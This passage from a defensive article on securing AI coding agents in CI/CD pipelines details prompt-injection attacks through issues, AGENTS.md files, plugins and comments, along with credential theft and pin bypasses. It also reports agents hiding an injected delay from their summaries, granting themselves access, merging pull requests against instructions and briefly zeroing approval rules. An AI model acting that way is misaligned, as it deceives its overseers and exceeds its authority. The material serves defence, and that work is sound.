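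Anthropic closed the GitHub App loophole within four days by requiring a human account by default. The other weaknesses took several rounds of fixes from February to April, with new bypasses in between. Anthropic turned off the public summary, restricted the GitHub commands in its triage workflow, and removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts. The action now also ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and paid RyotaK $4,800.

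RyotaK advises against letting people without write access start the agent, even in a job with few permissions. He has reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands. This is a strong reason not to let strangers start a full coding agent, but labelling an issue doesn't require one. The payments library can let anyone start a triage job in which the model receives the issue's text, has no tools and returns only a list of labels. Most of the attacks he describes would then have no command to exploit. If the maintainers also want the agent to search the code, they should start it themselves.

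The review agent can run automatically on pull requests from people with write access, but a maintainer must approve each run on a fork's pull request. The developer who fixed the yen rounding waits a little longer for the agent's comments, but the ordinary tests run immediately because they hold no secrets. Only a merge to the protected branch or a maintainer should start the deployment agent.

### When a pull request brings its own instructions

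Coding agents look for instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which sit in the repository and which the agent loads as guidance from its operator. The payments library's AGENTS.md might explain how to run the tests and tell the review agent to report any code that sends card data to a new address. An attacker could replace that guidance without getting anything merged:

1. The attacker opens a fork pull request that copies card numbers to an outside address. It also edits AGENTS.md to say that the maintainers have approved this address for fraud checks and that reviewers need not mention it.
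2. A maintainer approves the run and the review agent's workflow starts.
3. The workflow fetches the pull request's version of the repository, so that the agent can read the new code in context.
4. The agent starts in that folder, finds AGENTS.md and loads it as project guidance.
5. The agent reviews the change with the attacker's sentence among its operator's rules.

The false claim appears to come from the maintainers when it is in AGENTS.md, whereas in the pull request's description the agent would at least have received it as a contributor's statement.

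Ordinary CI/CD security forbids running strangers' code where secrets are available. StepSecurity describes how the awesome-go workflow fetched a contributor's code and then ran a script from it, so removing the step that ran the script would have removed the danger. This attack on an agent doesn't run any of the stranger's code. Fetching the code can be enough, because that puts the attacker's file where the agent looks for instructions.

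GitHub's separation of the two pull-request triggers doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that needs a stored model key can't run on a fork's change under `pull_request`, so a maintainer who wants reviews for outside contributors is tempted to use `pull_request_target` or a comment trigger, which provide the key. GitHub's stricter fetching action blocks the most common forms of step 3 there, but it doesn't stop an agent from fetching the files itself through a shell.

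A coding agent on a laptop can ask its user whether to trust a folder, but in a pipeline nobody is there to answer. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Google changed Gemini CLI's trust model for non-interactive environments after researchers bypassed the tool's execution restrictions. Google rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity score.

### NVIDIA's test and OpenAI's answer

An instruction file can also appear without being part of any pull request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested OpenAI's Codex. The team wrote a small Go program that printed a greeting and depended on a malicious library of their own. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and its task was to change the greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello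 OpenAI".

When run during the build, the library checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the instructions in this file. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left this out of its summary, commit message and pull request. It also added a code comment with an instruction for other AI tools not to mention the delay when they summarised the change.

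OpenAI acknowledged the report but, according to NVIDIA, concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build.

OpenAI's argument is strong for the program in the test. The malicious library was part of the finished program, so its author could have put the delay there without involving Codex. The library could also have edited the source files directly from inside the build environment.

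It is less convincing for a dependency that never reaches users, such as a tool that only runs the tests. A compromised test tool can use the instruction file to get the agent to write harmful code into the product, under a description that matches what the developer asked for. That code stays in the product after someone finds and removes the tool. In the test, the environment had no internet access, so the pull request was an obvious way for the attack to have an effect outside it.

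A careful reviewer would still see the delay in the changed code, and a compromised tool could have made a similar edit without an agent. OpenAI is right that the attack requires an existing compromise, but agents add work to the cleanup. After finding a malicious dependency, the payments library's maintainers would also have to recheck the changes their agents wrote while it was installed.

### Plugins, skills and a pin that nobody checked

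Instructions can also come from outside the repository. A skill is a package of guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin can bundle several skills with settings for tool servers, the programs that give an agent new abilities. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and two other companies published a common plugin format in August 2026. The payments library's maintainers might install a plugin that teaches the review agent the card industry's security rules. The plugin's author would then be guiding the agent on every pull request.

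A plugin can be harmless when the maintainers review it and become malicious later. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign in which attackers published imitations of real skills, waited for people to install them, and then changed them to steal credentials. One group of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though that number counts downloads, not separate victims.

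The usual defence is to pin each plugin to the commit that the marketplace reviewed. In September 2026, the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that this defence had failed in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked which code they had received.

The flaw in the first three agents was in how they used Git. Git normally allows a branch to have a name that looks like a commit hash, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git uses the branch when both exist. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a branch to supply different code, while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a related flaw in a later step.

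The agents repeated the faulty step whenever they updated a plugin. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the swapped code could reach existing users without them doing anything. A fresh runner has no old plugins to update, but a job that installs its plugins on every run repeats the faulty step each time.

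The branch trick depends on where the plugin is stored, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like full hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. GitHub pointed to this restriction in its reply, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, and the researchers answered that Copilot also supports plugins stored elsewhere. A team can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this does not protect against Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

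AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, and some of its wider claims need caution. It says that an earlier experimental skill took control of over 26,000 agents, but The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats that number as uncertain while accepting the method. The Plugin4Shell finding is better supported, because Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its research. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and won't fix it, so projects that still use it in their workflows have to switch to another agent or stop loading plugins.

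### Loading guidance only from reviewed sources

The most direct remedy is to load instruction files only from the protected branch. Anthropic's security guide for the Claude Code Action shows how to do this for privileged triggers. The workflow checks out the project's own branch into the main folder and the pull request into a subfolder, where the agent can read it as material to review. Often the agent doesn't need the pull request's files because, according to the guide, it can read the changes as a diff.

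The Claude Code Action also restores the project's configuration from the base branch, the one the pull request would merge into. Anthropic's lower-level "base action" doesn't do this or check who started the run. The names differ by one word, so the maintainers should check which their workflow uses. They also need to confirm that their agent ignores instruction files in the subfolder, since an AGENTS.md file can sit anywhere in Codex's working environment.

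This protection fails if a build step rewrites the files afterwards, as NVIDIA's library did. The agent should start from a clean copy, and the build and tests should run in a separate job that can't change the agent's instructions. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

People who understand what the instruction files do should review changes to them on the protected branch. GitHub lets a project name owners for particular files and require their approval before a merge. The files with owners should include instruction files, prompts, skills and plugin settings, along with the file that names the owners. The review agent's approval shouldn't count for these files. GitHub Next also advises teams to treat prompt templates and rule files as code. Hyrax (2026) claims in a vendor blog post that people typically merge instruction files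 without scrutiny because review tools focus on source code. The post gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable because a malicious sentence can look like ordinary documentation and will influence every later run.

The fix for plugins is a single check after each fetch, in which the software compares the commit actually in the folder with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR notes that a marketplace can't do this for the agent, because the agent resolves the pin on its own machine. A team that can't wait for its vendor to add the check can fetch the plugin in a fixed step, run the check there and give the agent only the verified copy. Storing that copy in the project's own repository is simpler still, because the owners' review then covers every update.

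Even a correctly verified plugin may tell the agent to read a web page, and the page's owner can change the text after the review. The maintainers should remove such links or copy the linked text into the plugin. But the agent still has to read the code under review, so an attacker who can no longer edit AGENTS.md can put the story about the fraud-detection service in a code comment, and the agent may believe it.

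## Limiting the agent's credentials, network access and writes

The story about the fraud-detection service may mislead the review agent no matter how well the maintainers protect its instruction files. They therefore have to limit which credentials a misled agent can reach, which network addresses it can contact, and which changes it can make before anyone checks them. Ordinary pipelines have such limits too, but they largely rely on the programs inside a job to behave as written.

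### Secrets within the agent's reach

A job usually receives its secrets as environment variables, which are named values that programs in the job can read. GitHub masks these secrets in the job's log by replacing their exact values with asterisks. Masking works well against accidental leaks, such as when a script prints more than the maintainer expected. The maintainer can read the script to confirm that it won't search the machine for other secrets or post them in public.

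An engineer can't read an agent's steps in advance. If instructions in a malicious issue lead an agent with a shell to look for credentials, it can search the runner's configuration files, SSH keys and logs. It can then upload what it finds. GitHub's *Under the hood* points out that it can also post the credentials in a public issue, pull request or comment. Masking hides credentials in the log but not in these places. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) rates scanning for text that looks like a credential as only moderately effective, because new formats can slip through.

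In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated such thefts against three widely used agents that run on GitHub Actions, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. They called the method "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the term for how attackers direct hacked machines from their own servers. This attack needs no such server because GitHub carries both the malicious text and the stolen credentials.

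| Agent | Attacker's text | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The Anthropic key and the job's GitHub token, posted as review "findings" | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 |
| Gemini CLI Action | A fake section of instructions | The Gemini key, posted as an issue comment | Google paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue that someone assigned to Copilot | Four credentials, including the job's GitHub token | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500 |

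The Copilot case is the most useful for judging defences because GitHub had already given the agent a filter for sensitive environment variables, a secret scanner and a network firewall, and together they were not enough. All three tried to stop secrets from leaking out of a job that still contained them. GitHub is probably right that the problem is architectural, but that is a reason to change the architecture.

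These were demonstrations. Techzine gives no success rates and reports no thefts by criminals. The payments library's triage agent would still be an easy target for the same method, because anyone can start it and an ordinary job would have to hold its model key.

### Designing for an agent that misbehaves

A safer approach is to give the agent no secrets. GitHub Agentic Workflows is the most fully documented attempt to do this in a pipeline. Its compiler turns the maintainer's prose description and settings into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, in strict mode the compiler blocks write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the agent's list of network addresses. The compiler also pins actions to commit hashes.

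GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it has. Limits on its credentials, network access and writes apply whether an attacker, a bug or the model's own decision causes this behavior. The usual pipeline rule, which keeps strangers' code away from secrets, doesn't address actions the agent takes without being told to.

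Everything in a normal GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain, so any program can reach almost everything the others can. This is convenient when people who trust each other write the scripts, but when the job includes an agent, one bad decision by the agent can affect the whole job.

GitHub's threat model excludes some attacks, including those that use hardware flaws or covert channels, which hide a message in something that looks innocent. In principle, an agent could leak a secret a few bits at a time through its choice of labels, and no scanner would detect it. This gap is easier to accept if the agent has no access to secrets.

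The design has three layers, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Layer | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate: the runner's virtual machine, containers and network rules | Which programs can reach each other's memory, files and connections | A flaw in the firewall, tool gateway, container software, operating system or hardware |
| Configuration: the settings and the compiler | Which components run, how they connect, and which tokens each one gets | A mistake or an overly generous setting |
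| Planning: the sequence of stages | What each stage may do and what it may pass to the next | A stage that allows too much, or an error in the checks between stages |

The substrate is supposed to stay secure even if an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container. If it fails, the other layers may fail too. A strong substrate doesn't make up for bad settings. If the payments library's maintainers mistakenly put the PyPI token in the triage agent's container, the agent could read it even if the container worked perfectly.

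### Keeping the keys outside the container

The agent needs a key for its model and, if it reads the repository through GitHub's tools, a GitHub token. The design keeps both out of the agent's container. A proxy in a separate container adds the key to the agent's model requests and forwards them. A gateway in another container connects the agent to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside programs. When the agent asks to read an issue, a tool server with its own credential fetches the text.

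An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't copy the model key, but may still be able to use it. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate code that already runs inside the agent's container. Such code could spend the project's money on model requests until the run ends. A stolen key would be much worse, because the thief could use it from anywhere until someone revoked it. The maintainers still need spending and time limits, and they have to check that the proxy supports their chosen agent.

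Hiding files is harder because coding agents need compilers, interpreters and other programs from the runner. GitHub gives the agent a restricted view of the runner's disk, where it can use these programs but not change them. Its descriptions of this view differ. *Under the hood* describes mounting the whole disk as read-only and covering selected folders with empty ones. *Security Architecture* says the agent gets only some of the system folders, but can read and write the home and temporary folders.

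Command-line tools often save logins in the home folder, and the researchers escaped from the Codex sandbox through the temporary folder. The maintainers shouldn't log in to anything before the agent starts, or leave other programs running that communicate through files the agent can reach.

### Egress control

Egress control limits which network addresses a job may contact. In GitHub's design, the agent can reach the internet only through a proxy that checks each requested domain against an allowlist. The setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent. Maintainers can allow individual domains or ready-made groups, such as the Python group, which includes PyPI.

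Ordinary pipelines also limit network access, but doing so takes more care with an agent. A script that builds the payments library contacts mostly the same addresses on every run, so a maintainer can list them once and block the rest. An agent that repairs failing tests might look for documentation on a different site each week, so the maintainer may be tempted to allow far more access than it needs. The triage agent is easy to restrict because it doesn't need to install packages or read websites.

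An allowlist controls where traffic goes, but an allowed site can still contain hostile material. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, so an agent that can reach PyPI can install an attacker's package and run its install script. The container then has to limit the damage. Data can also leak through an allowed site that accepts posts or uploads, as happened with GitHub in the Comment and Control attacks.

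US government agencies recommend similar controls. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for incidents with AI agents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These include least-privilege access, single-use machines, and strict network allowlists behind a monitored gateway. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks, but they can also apply to those that deploy agents. The agencies want organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. A pipeline team needs to expect this too, because one forgotten allowlist entry can undermine the other controls.

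### Staged writes

Even an agent without secrets can flood a project with useless pull requests or post offensive links. GitHub addresses this with staged writes, in which the agent can only propose a change and a separate job checks it before applying it. For example, the triage agent's labelling tool only adds a line to a file. After the agent stops, another job with a write token reads the file and determines whether to change anything.

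This resembles the two-workflow split for fork pull requests. Here, though, a model produces the output, which could be almost anything, so the second job needs precise rules about what to accept. GitHub requires the proposals to be passed as artifacts, not through shared files or environment variables, and says each job that writes should have only the permissions it needs.

The maintainers limit the type and number of changes an agent can make. For example, they might let it open up to three pull requests per run but no issues. The writing job also cleans the text, for example by removing links to sites that aren't on the allowlist. If a proposal breaks a rule, the job rejects it instead of trying to repair it. The product also has a preview mode that shows what it would have done, so a team can watch a new agent for a few weeks before letting it change anything.

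Limits on the number of writes apply to each run separately. An agent allowed three pull requests per run could open 150 if strangers started it 50 times, unless the maintainers also limit how often it runs.

GitHub's permissions also allow more than many tasks need. The job that applies labels needs the same permission to write to issues as the job that posts comments, so only the labelling job's own code limits it to labels. If that code pasted the model's answer into a shell command, as GitHub's old summary template did, the answer could inject commands that use the job's token for more than labelling.

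### A second model checks the first

Before any staged write takes effect, another job checks the agent's proposed changes. By default, it has a second AI agent look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in them. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the second agent answers yes or no for each category, and any yes blocks all the changes. The changes also stay blocked if the check crashes or loses its connection.

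The checking agent has no write permissions and doesn't share the first agent's runtime, but it normally uses the same AI engine, which makes it less independent than it seems. Suppose a malicious issue fools the triage agent and the checker in 2% of runs each. Both would fail in only 0.04% of runs if their mistakes were independent, but the rate stays close to 2% if the wording that fools one usually fools the other. The checker also receives the first agent's prompt, which can include the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text aimed at both agents.

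Teams can choose a different engine for the check and add ordinary scanners, which persuasive text can't influence. They need to be careful when copying GitHub's examples, though, because one refers to the secret scanner TruffleHog by its main branch and another downloads an installation script from the internet and runs it. The Trivy attack is a reason to pin security scanners too. The compiler can replace the branch name with a commit hash, but the downloaded script has no such protection.

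The check can also raise false alarms. GitHub suggests refining the check's instructions or temporarily switching it off while looking for the cause. A maintainer might forget to turn it back on, so changing that setting should require a second person's approval.

### One triage run

Suppose an attacker opens an issue titled "Checkout fails for yen" in a payments library's repository. A hidden comment in the issue tells the repository's AI agent to find the project's keys, post them in a reply with a link to a fake update, and label the issue "approved". The maintainers have given the agent only one tool, which proposes up to two labels from a fixed list. They let anyone start the agent, but it can reach only the default network addresses.

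1. The first job checks who opened the issue. The maintainers have opened this workflow to everyone, so it continues.
2. The next job cleans the issue's text. It turns the hidden comment into visible text in parentheses and replaces the attacker's link with "(redacted)". The instructions themselves survive because they are ordinary English.
3. The agent starts in its container. Suppose the model follows the attacker's instructions. It finds no model key and has no tool for posting a reply. If it somehow ran code that contacted the attacker's server, the firewall would block and record the attempt. It can only propose labels.
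4. The job searches its output files for the exact values of the project's known secrets, masks any it finds, and uploads the proposal.
5. The second model checks the proposal. If it notices the injection, the run fails and the issue stays unlabelled.
6. If the second model misses it, the labelling job still rejects "approved" because that label isn't on the list.
7. A final job writes a summary of the run for the maintainers.

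The attacker would have a better chance of success by asking the agent for a permitted label. If the issue reports a serious fault and the agent labels it "question", the label could pass every check, and a maintainer who deals with bugs first might not see the issue for days. The maintainers should also confirm that the labelling job can change only the issue that started the run, because Google's example for Gemini CLI lacked that check.

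GitHub records what happens at each boundary. The firewall logs the addresses the agent tried to contact, the model proxy logs information about the agent's model requests, and the tool gateway logs its tool calls. These records are useful after an incident partly because they come from outside the agent's container. GitHub also records sensitive actions inside the container, such as reading environment variables, but an attacker who controls the container might be able to tamper with those records.

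Another possible weak point in the published sequence is that the agent's job restores a cache when it starts and saves one when it finishes, before the second model has checked anything. GitHub's specification separates the agent's stored memory by trust level to reduce the risk that a less trusted run might poison what a more trusted one later reads. Even so, the payments library's release job shouldn't use a cache.

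### What the design costs

GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from agents trades some usefulness for security. Some coding agents are designed to run with full access to the machine and stop working in a simple container. Every new tool or package source may need another entry in the settings. A simple labelling task now takes several jobs, and the default check adds a second model run. The triage agent could receive 100 issues on a bad day, which would mean up to 200 model runs.

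The filters can also make an agent less helpful. By default, GitHub hides content in public repositories from the agent's tools unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. A triage agent that searches old issues for duplicates would therefore miss most of the reports from ordinary users. Maintainers can lower this threshold, or trusted reviewers can release individual items by adding an approval label. The labels the triage agent is allowed to add must not include this one, because an attacker might otherwise get the agent to approve the attacker's text.

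The design also cannot catch every harmful change that stays within its limits. Suppose the payments library has an agent that may open one documentation pull request per run. An attacker gets it to change one letter of the package name in the installation instructions, so that new users install the attacker's package instead. The pull request is of the right type, is within the number limit, and contains no secrets or suspicious links. The second model might detect the changed letter, but it is not guaranteed to.

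GitHub's specification warns that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within the configured limits, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. It also notes that someone who takes over the source repository can change the workflow, so branch protection is still necessary.

Most of the evidence for the design comes from GitHub. InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* quotes practitioners who approve of it, including Eddie Aftandilian of XBOW, who says the guardrails make agents practical in production repositories. Their approval isn't evidence from testing. In its specification, GitHub rates many of its own protections, some as "high". The May 2026 version had no standard set of tests, though it recommended one for a future version. The case for removing secrets depends less on these ratings, because an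 agent without access to a key can't leak it.

### Ordinary workflows and other platforms

Many teams run agents in ordinary workflows, which don't have these protections by default. According to Techzine, the security roadmap GitHub published for GitHub Actions in March 2026 included two planned features, scoped secrets and an egress firewall. Scoped secrets would narrow which runs can receive a credential, and the firewall would limit network access for ordinary jobs. A team shouldn't count either feature as a control until it has turned the feature on and seen it block something.

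Teams can build much of the design themselves. They can run the agent in a job with a read-only token and no stored secrets except the model key, save its answer as an artifact, and let a second job validate and apply it. Without a proxy, the agent's job has to hold the model key, so each agent should have its own key with a low spending limit. If someone steals the triage agent's key, the maintainers can then revoke it without stopping the review agent.

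Other pipeline platforms have similar ordinary controls. GitLab, for example, can mask a stored variable in logs and restrict it to jobs on protected branches or tags. These settings keep the variable away from a stranger's branch, but they don't protect it from an agent running in a job that receives it. The network part of GitHub's design uses standard Linux components, including containers, firewall rules and the Squid proxy, so a team that controls its own runners can build something similar elsewhere. The team then has to maintain the checks that GitHub's compiler would have added.

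### An identity for each agent

Limiting a credential is harder if several people and programs share it. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described teams that deploy agents repeating old mistakes, such as lending the agent a person's login or giving it a long-lived key with broad access. Anyone who holds an ordinary API key can use it, so the key doesn't prove who is using it. If the payments library's agents all used one maintainer's personal token, the records would list her as the person who approved changes and withdrew releases, even when an agent did it.

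NIST followed this with ten design principles on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE (2026). More than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper informed them. The table applies their main ideas, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, to the payments library.

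| NIST's idea | In the payments library |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | The three agents use separate accounts, and the records show which person or event started each run |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The token for applying labels expires after the job, and the maintainers can cut off one agent without stopping the others |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | A fixed program checks each request by the deployment agent against rules it can't change |
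| People take part when the stakes rise | A maintainer approves every release |
| A tamper-evident record shows what happened | Logs go somewhere the agents can't edit |

In a pipeline, the identity requirement helps maintainers trace an agent's actions and revoke its access. Many workflows shared the token of Trivy's bot account, so revoking it would have affected all of them, and its use alone couldn't show which workflow had leaked it. GitHub's automatic job tokens are better because each job gets a new one, but changes made with them normally appear under a shared bot account. GitHub Agentic Workflows partly makes up for this by adding a footer that names the workflow and links to the run. A separate GitHub App for each agent would give maintainers a clearer record of which agent made each change and a separate set of permissions to revoke.

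*Agentic identity and access control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, goes further. It recommends giving the agent a short-lived identity tied to facts that a program can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would check these facts again before every critical operation. This could catch a deployment agent whose code someone had replaced, but not one misled by false information it had read, because its code and model would be unchanged.

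### Permissions decided outside the model

NIST's separation between permission and decision addresses that weakness. In a confused deputy attack, someone steers a trusted program into using its powers for the wrong party. The review agent would be a confused deputy if it approved the change that copies card numbers. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Preventing the attack takes several of the tenets together, including narrow permissions and access decisions that always follow the same rules.

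An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer of such systems, describes an office assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The developer proposes recording exactly what a person has agreed to, such as one request for one dashboard, and having another program check the agent's action against that record. The permission works once and expires if nobody uses it.

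For the payments library, such a record could name version 4.2.1, the exact commit, and a single upload to PyPI. The deployment agent could prepare the release and ask for approval, but the publishing job would accept only a matching record that a maintainer had confirmed. If the agent changed the commit afterwards, the record would no longer match. The agent must not be able to confirm the record itself, so confirmation could require the maintainer's passkey. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated comment telling it to use its best judgement as permission, but with this check such a comment would not authorise the upload. The job can still use a short-lived publishing credential, which it requests only after checking the record.

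The standards for these controls are still incomplete. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says standards are normally much more mature when his team starts such a project. Most respondents to NIST want to extend existing standards rather than replace them. Separate accounts, expiring tokens and a fixed publishing job are already available, so the payments library can use them before the standards are finished.

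Requests for human approval also need limits. NIST warns about consent fatigue, in which an agent asks so often that people click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts one after another until the victim accepts. If the payments library's maintainers had to confirm every label, they might soon confirm releases just as carelessly.

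## Reviewing changes that agents write or approve

A maintainer who confirms releases without checking them can also approve code without checking it. Most teams rely on a second person's approval to stop bad changes, but an agent can now write the change, approve it, or both.

### What a second person's approval is for

Under the two-person rule, which auditors call separation of duties, someone other than the author must accept a change before it takes effect. The rule guards against honest mistakes, dishonest developers, and attackers who have stolen one developer's account. SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted humans to agree to a change at Level 4 of the source track, and their approval must cover the final version, including any edits made during review.

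The rule assumes that the author and the reviewer are different people who each answer for their decisions. It also assumes that their mistakes are independent, so the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing what the author missed, and that the reviewer has time to read the change. Agents weaken these assumptions because one person can run many agents, two copies of a model tend to overlook the same things, and agents write faster than people read.

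SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from two-person review, provided that no single person can influence its identity or codebase. An agent is a poor fit for this exemption because one person may be able to change its behaviour with a paragraph of text, even if nobody can change its code alone.

### Who wrote the change and who approved it

| Author | Reviewer | What the approval shows |
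|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person who didn't request the change | One person wanted the change and another accepted it |
| Person | Agent | A model found nothing that it treated as a reason to refuse |
| Agent | A different agent | Two models agreed |
| Agent, at a person's request | The same agent | One person wanted the change |

When a person reviews an agent's change, the approval can still mean nearly what it does for code written by people. The main loophole is that a developer could ask an agent for a change and then approve it herself. GitHub closes it for its own coding agent by not counting the requester's approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When people are involved, they are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently.

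An independent reviewer can also miss decisions that nobody made deliberately. An agent asked to fix yen rounding might round half a yen up, and the diff would show only the resulting code. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) suggests that the pull request's description should list every choice the task left open, and that such choices may need a second reviewer. No one has tested these suggestions with software teams. The diff also doesn't show what the agent did while writing it. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code still often approved some type of agent action without looking closely.

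When a person writes a change and an agent reviews it, the approval shows only that the model raised no objection. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. However, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so a contributor can rewrite those instructions in the same pull request. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, which is convenient when Copilot only comments but risky when its approval counts.

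In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use the term "closed-loop AI review" for changes that one agent writes and another reviews, even if people also reviewed some of them. The second agent can catch mistakes, but no person has necessarily accepted the change. Using another company's model for the second agent probably makes shared blind spots less likely, but it doesn't add human approval.

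If an agent writes a change at someone's request and then approves it, the approval offers no protection against that person. Someone who stole a maintainer's account could ask for code that sends card numbers to a new address, and the agent would review the code against the thief's own request.

### When an agent approves under a person's name

Sometimes the record can't show which of these cases applies. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined his own startup, where three people worked with coding agents that used their GitHub accounts. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the main branch received 263 merges, excluding those from a dependency bot. Every one had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted every approval through Manji's account.

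Manji made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents. He kept no record of which were his, so nobody can now tell who made each decision, and an auditor would see 71 approvals by the technical lead.

The agents' access to his account also let them change the branch rules. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. The 27% figure is weak evidence about other teams, because this was one tiny company and Manji directed the agents he was studying.

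### Branch rules that require a person

The payments library's maintainers can set up GitHub so that an agent's approval doesn't pass for a person's:

- Give each agent its own account, and keep the credentials that people use for approvals out of its reach.
- Write a code-owners file that covers the whole repository and lists only people, then require a code owner's approval. This is necessary because on GitHub, an account that may open pull requests may also review them.
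- Leave Copilot's approvals off, and switch off the setting that counts approvals from GitHub Actions. When GitHub (2022) introduced that setting, it left such approvals enabled to avoid breaking existing workflows.
- Cancel approvals when the code changes, and require someone other than the last person to push code to approve the latest version.
- Let only people change the branch rules.

GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explains that teams can exempt the agent from selected rulesets, for example because it couldn't sign commits at the time. The signing rule should be in a separate ruleset from the review rule, or the agent will be exempt from review as well.

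Manji recommends separate identities and a code-owners file that lists only people, but he hadn't tried either when he wrote the paper. The code-owner rule guarantees only one person's approval. If a project requires two approvals, an agent whose approvals count could provide the other.

### How many bugs agent reviewers miss

Agent reviewers miss many bugs even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source repositories. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%.

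The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64.2% is a good argument for using agents as reviewers, since the original review had missed all of those bugs. Human reviewers had by definition caught every bug in the first group, so the 79.6% doesn't show that agents outperform people. On private code from one large company, agents scored up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs depended on code outside the diff. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions or code comments, which is a particular problem if another agent wrote them.

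*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a much lower result, with the best systems catching about a third of known defects. The two open systems in that test couldn't run code or use other tools, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a maintainer who judged it by its comments would probably trust it far too much.

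Some security flaws are much harder to find than others. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. Every agent but one caught at least nine in ten of the flaws that nearly all the other agents found, so a team learns more about a reviewer by testing it on harder flaws.

These tests measure whether an agent mentions a bug, not whether it refuses to approve the change. They also use accidental bugs, and a deliberately hidden flaw is probably harder to find.

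### What happened when one company doubled its output

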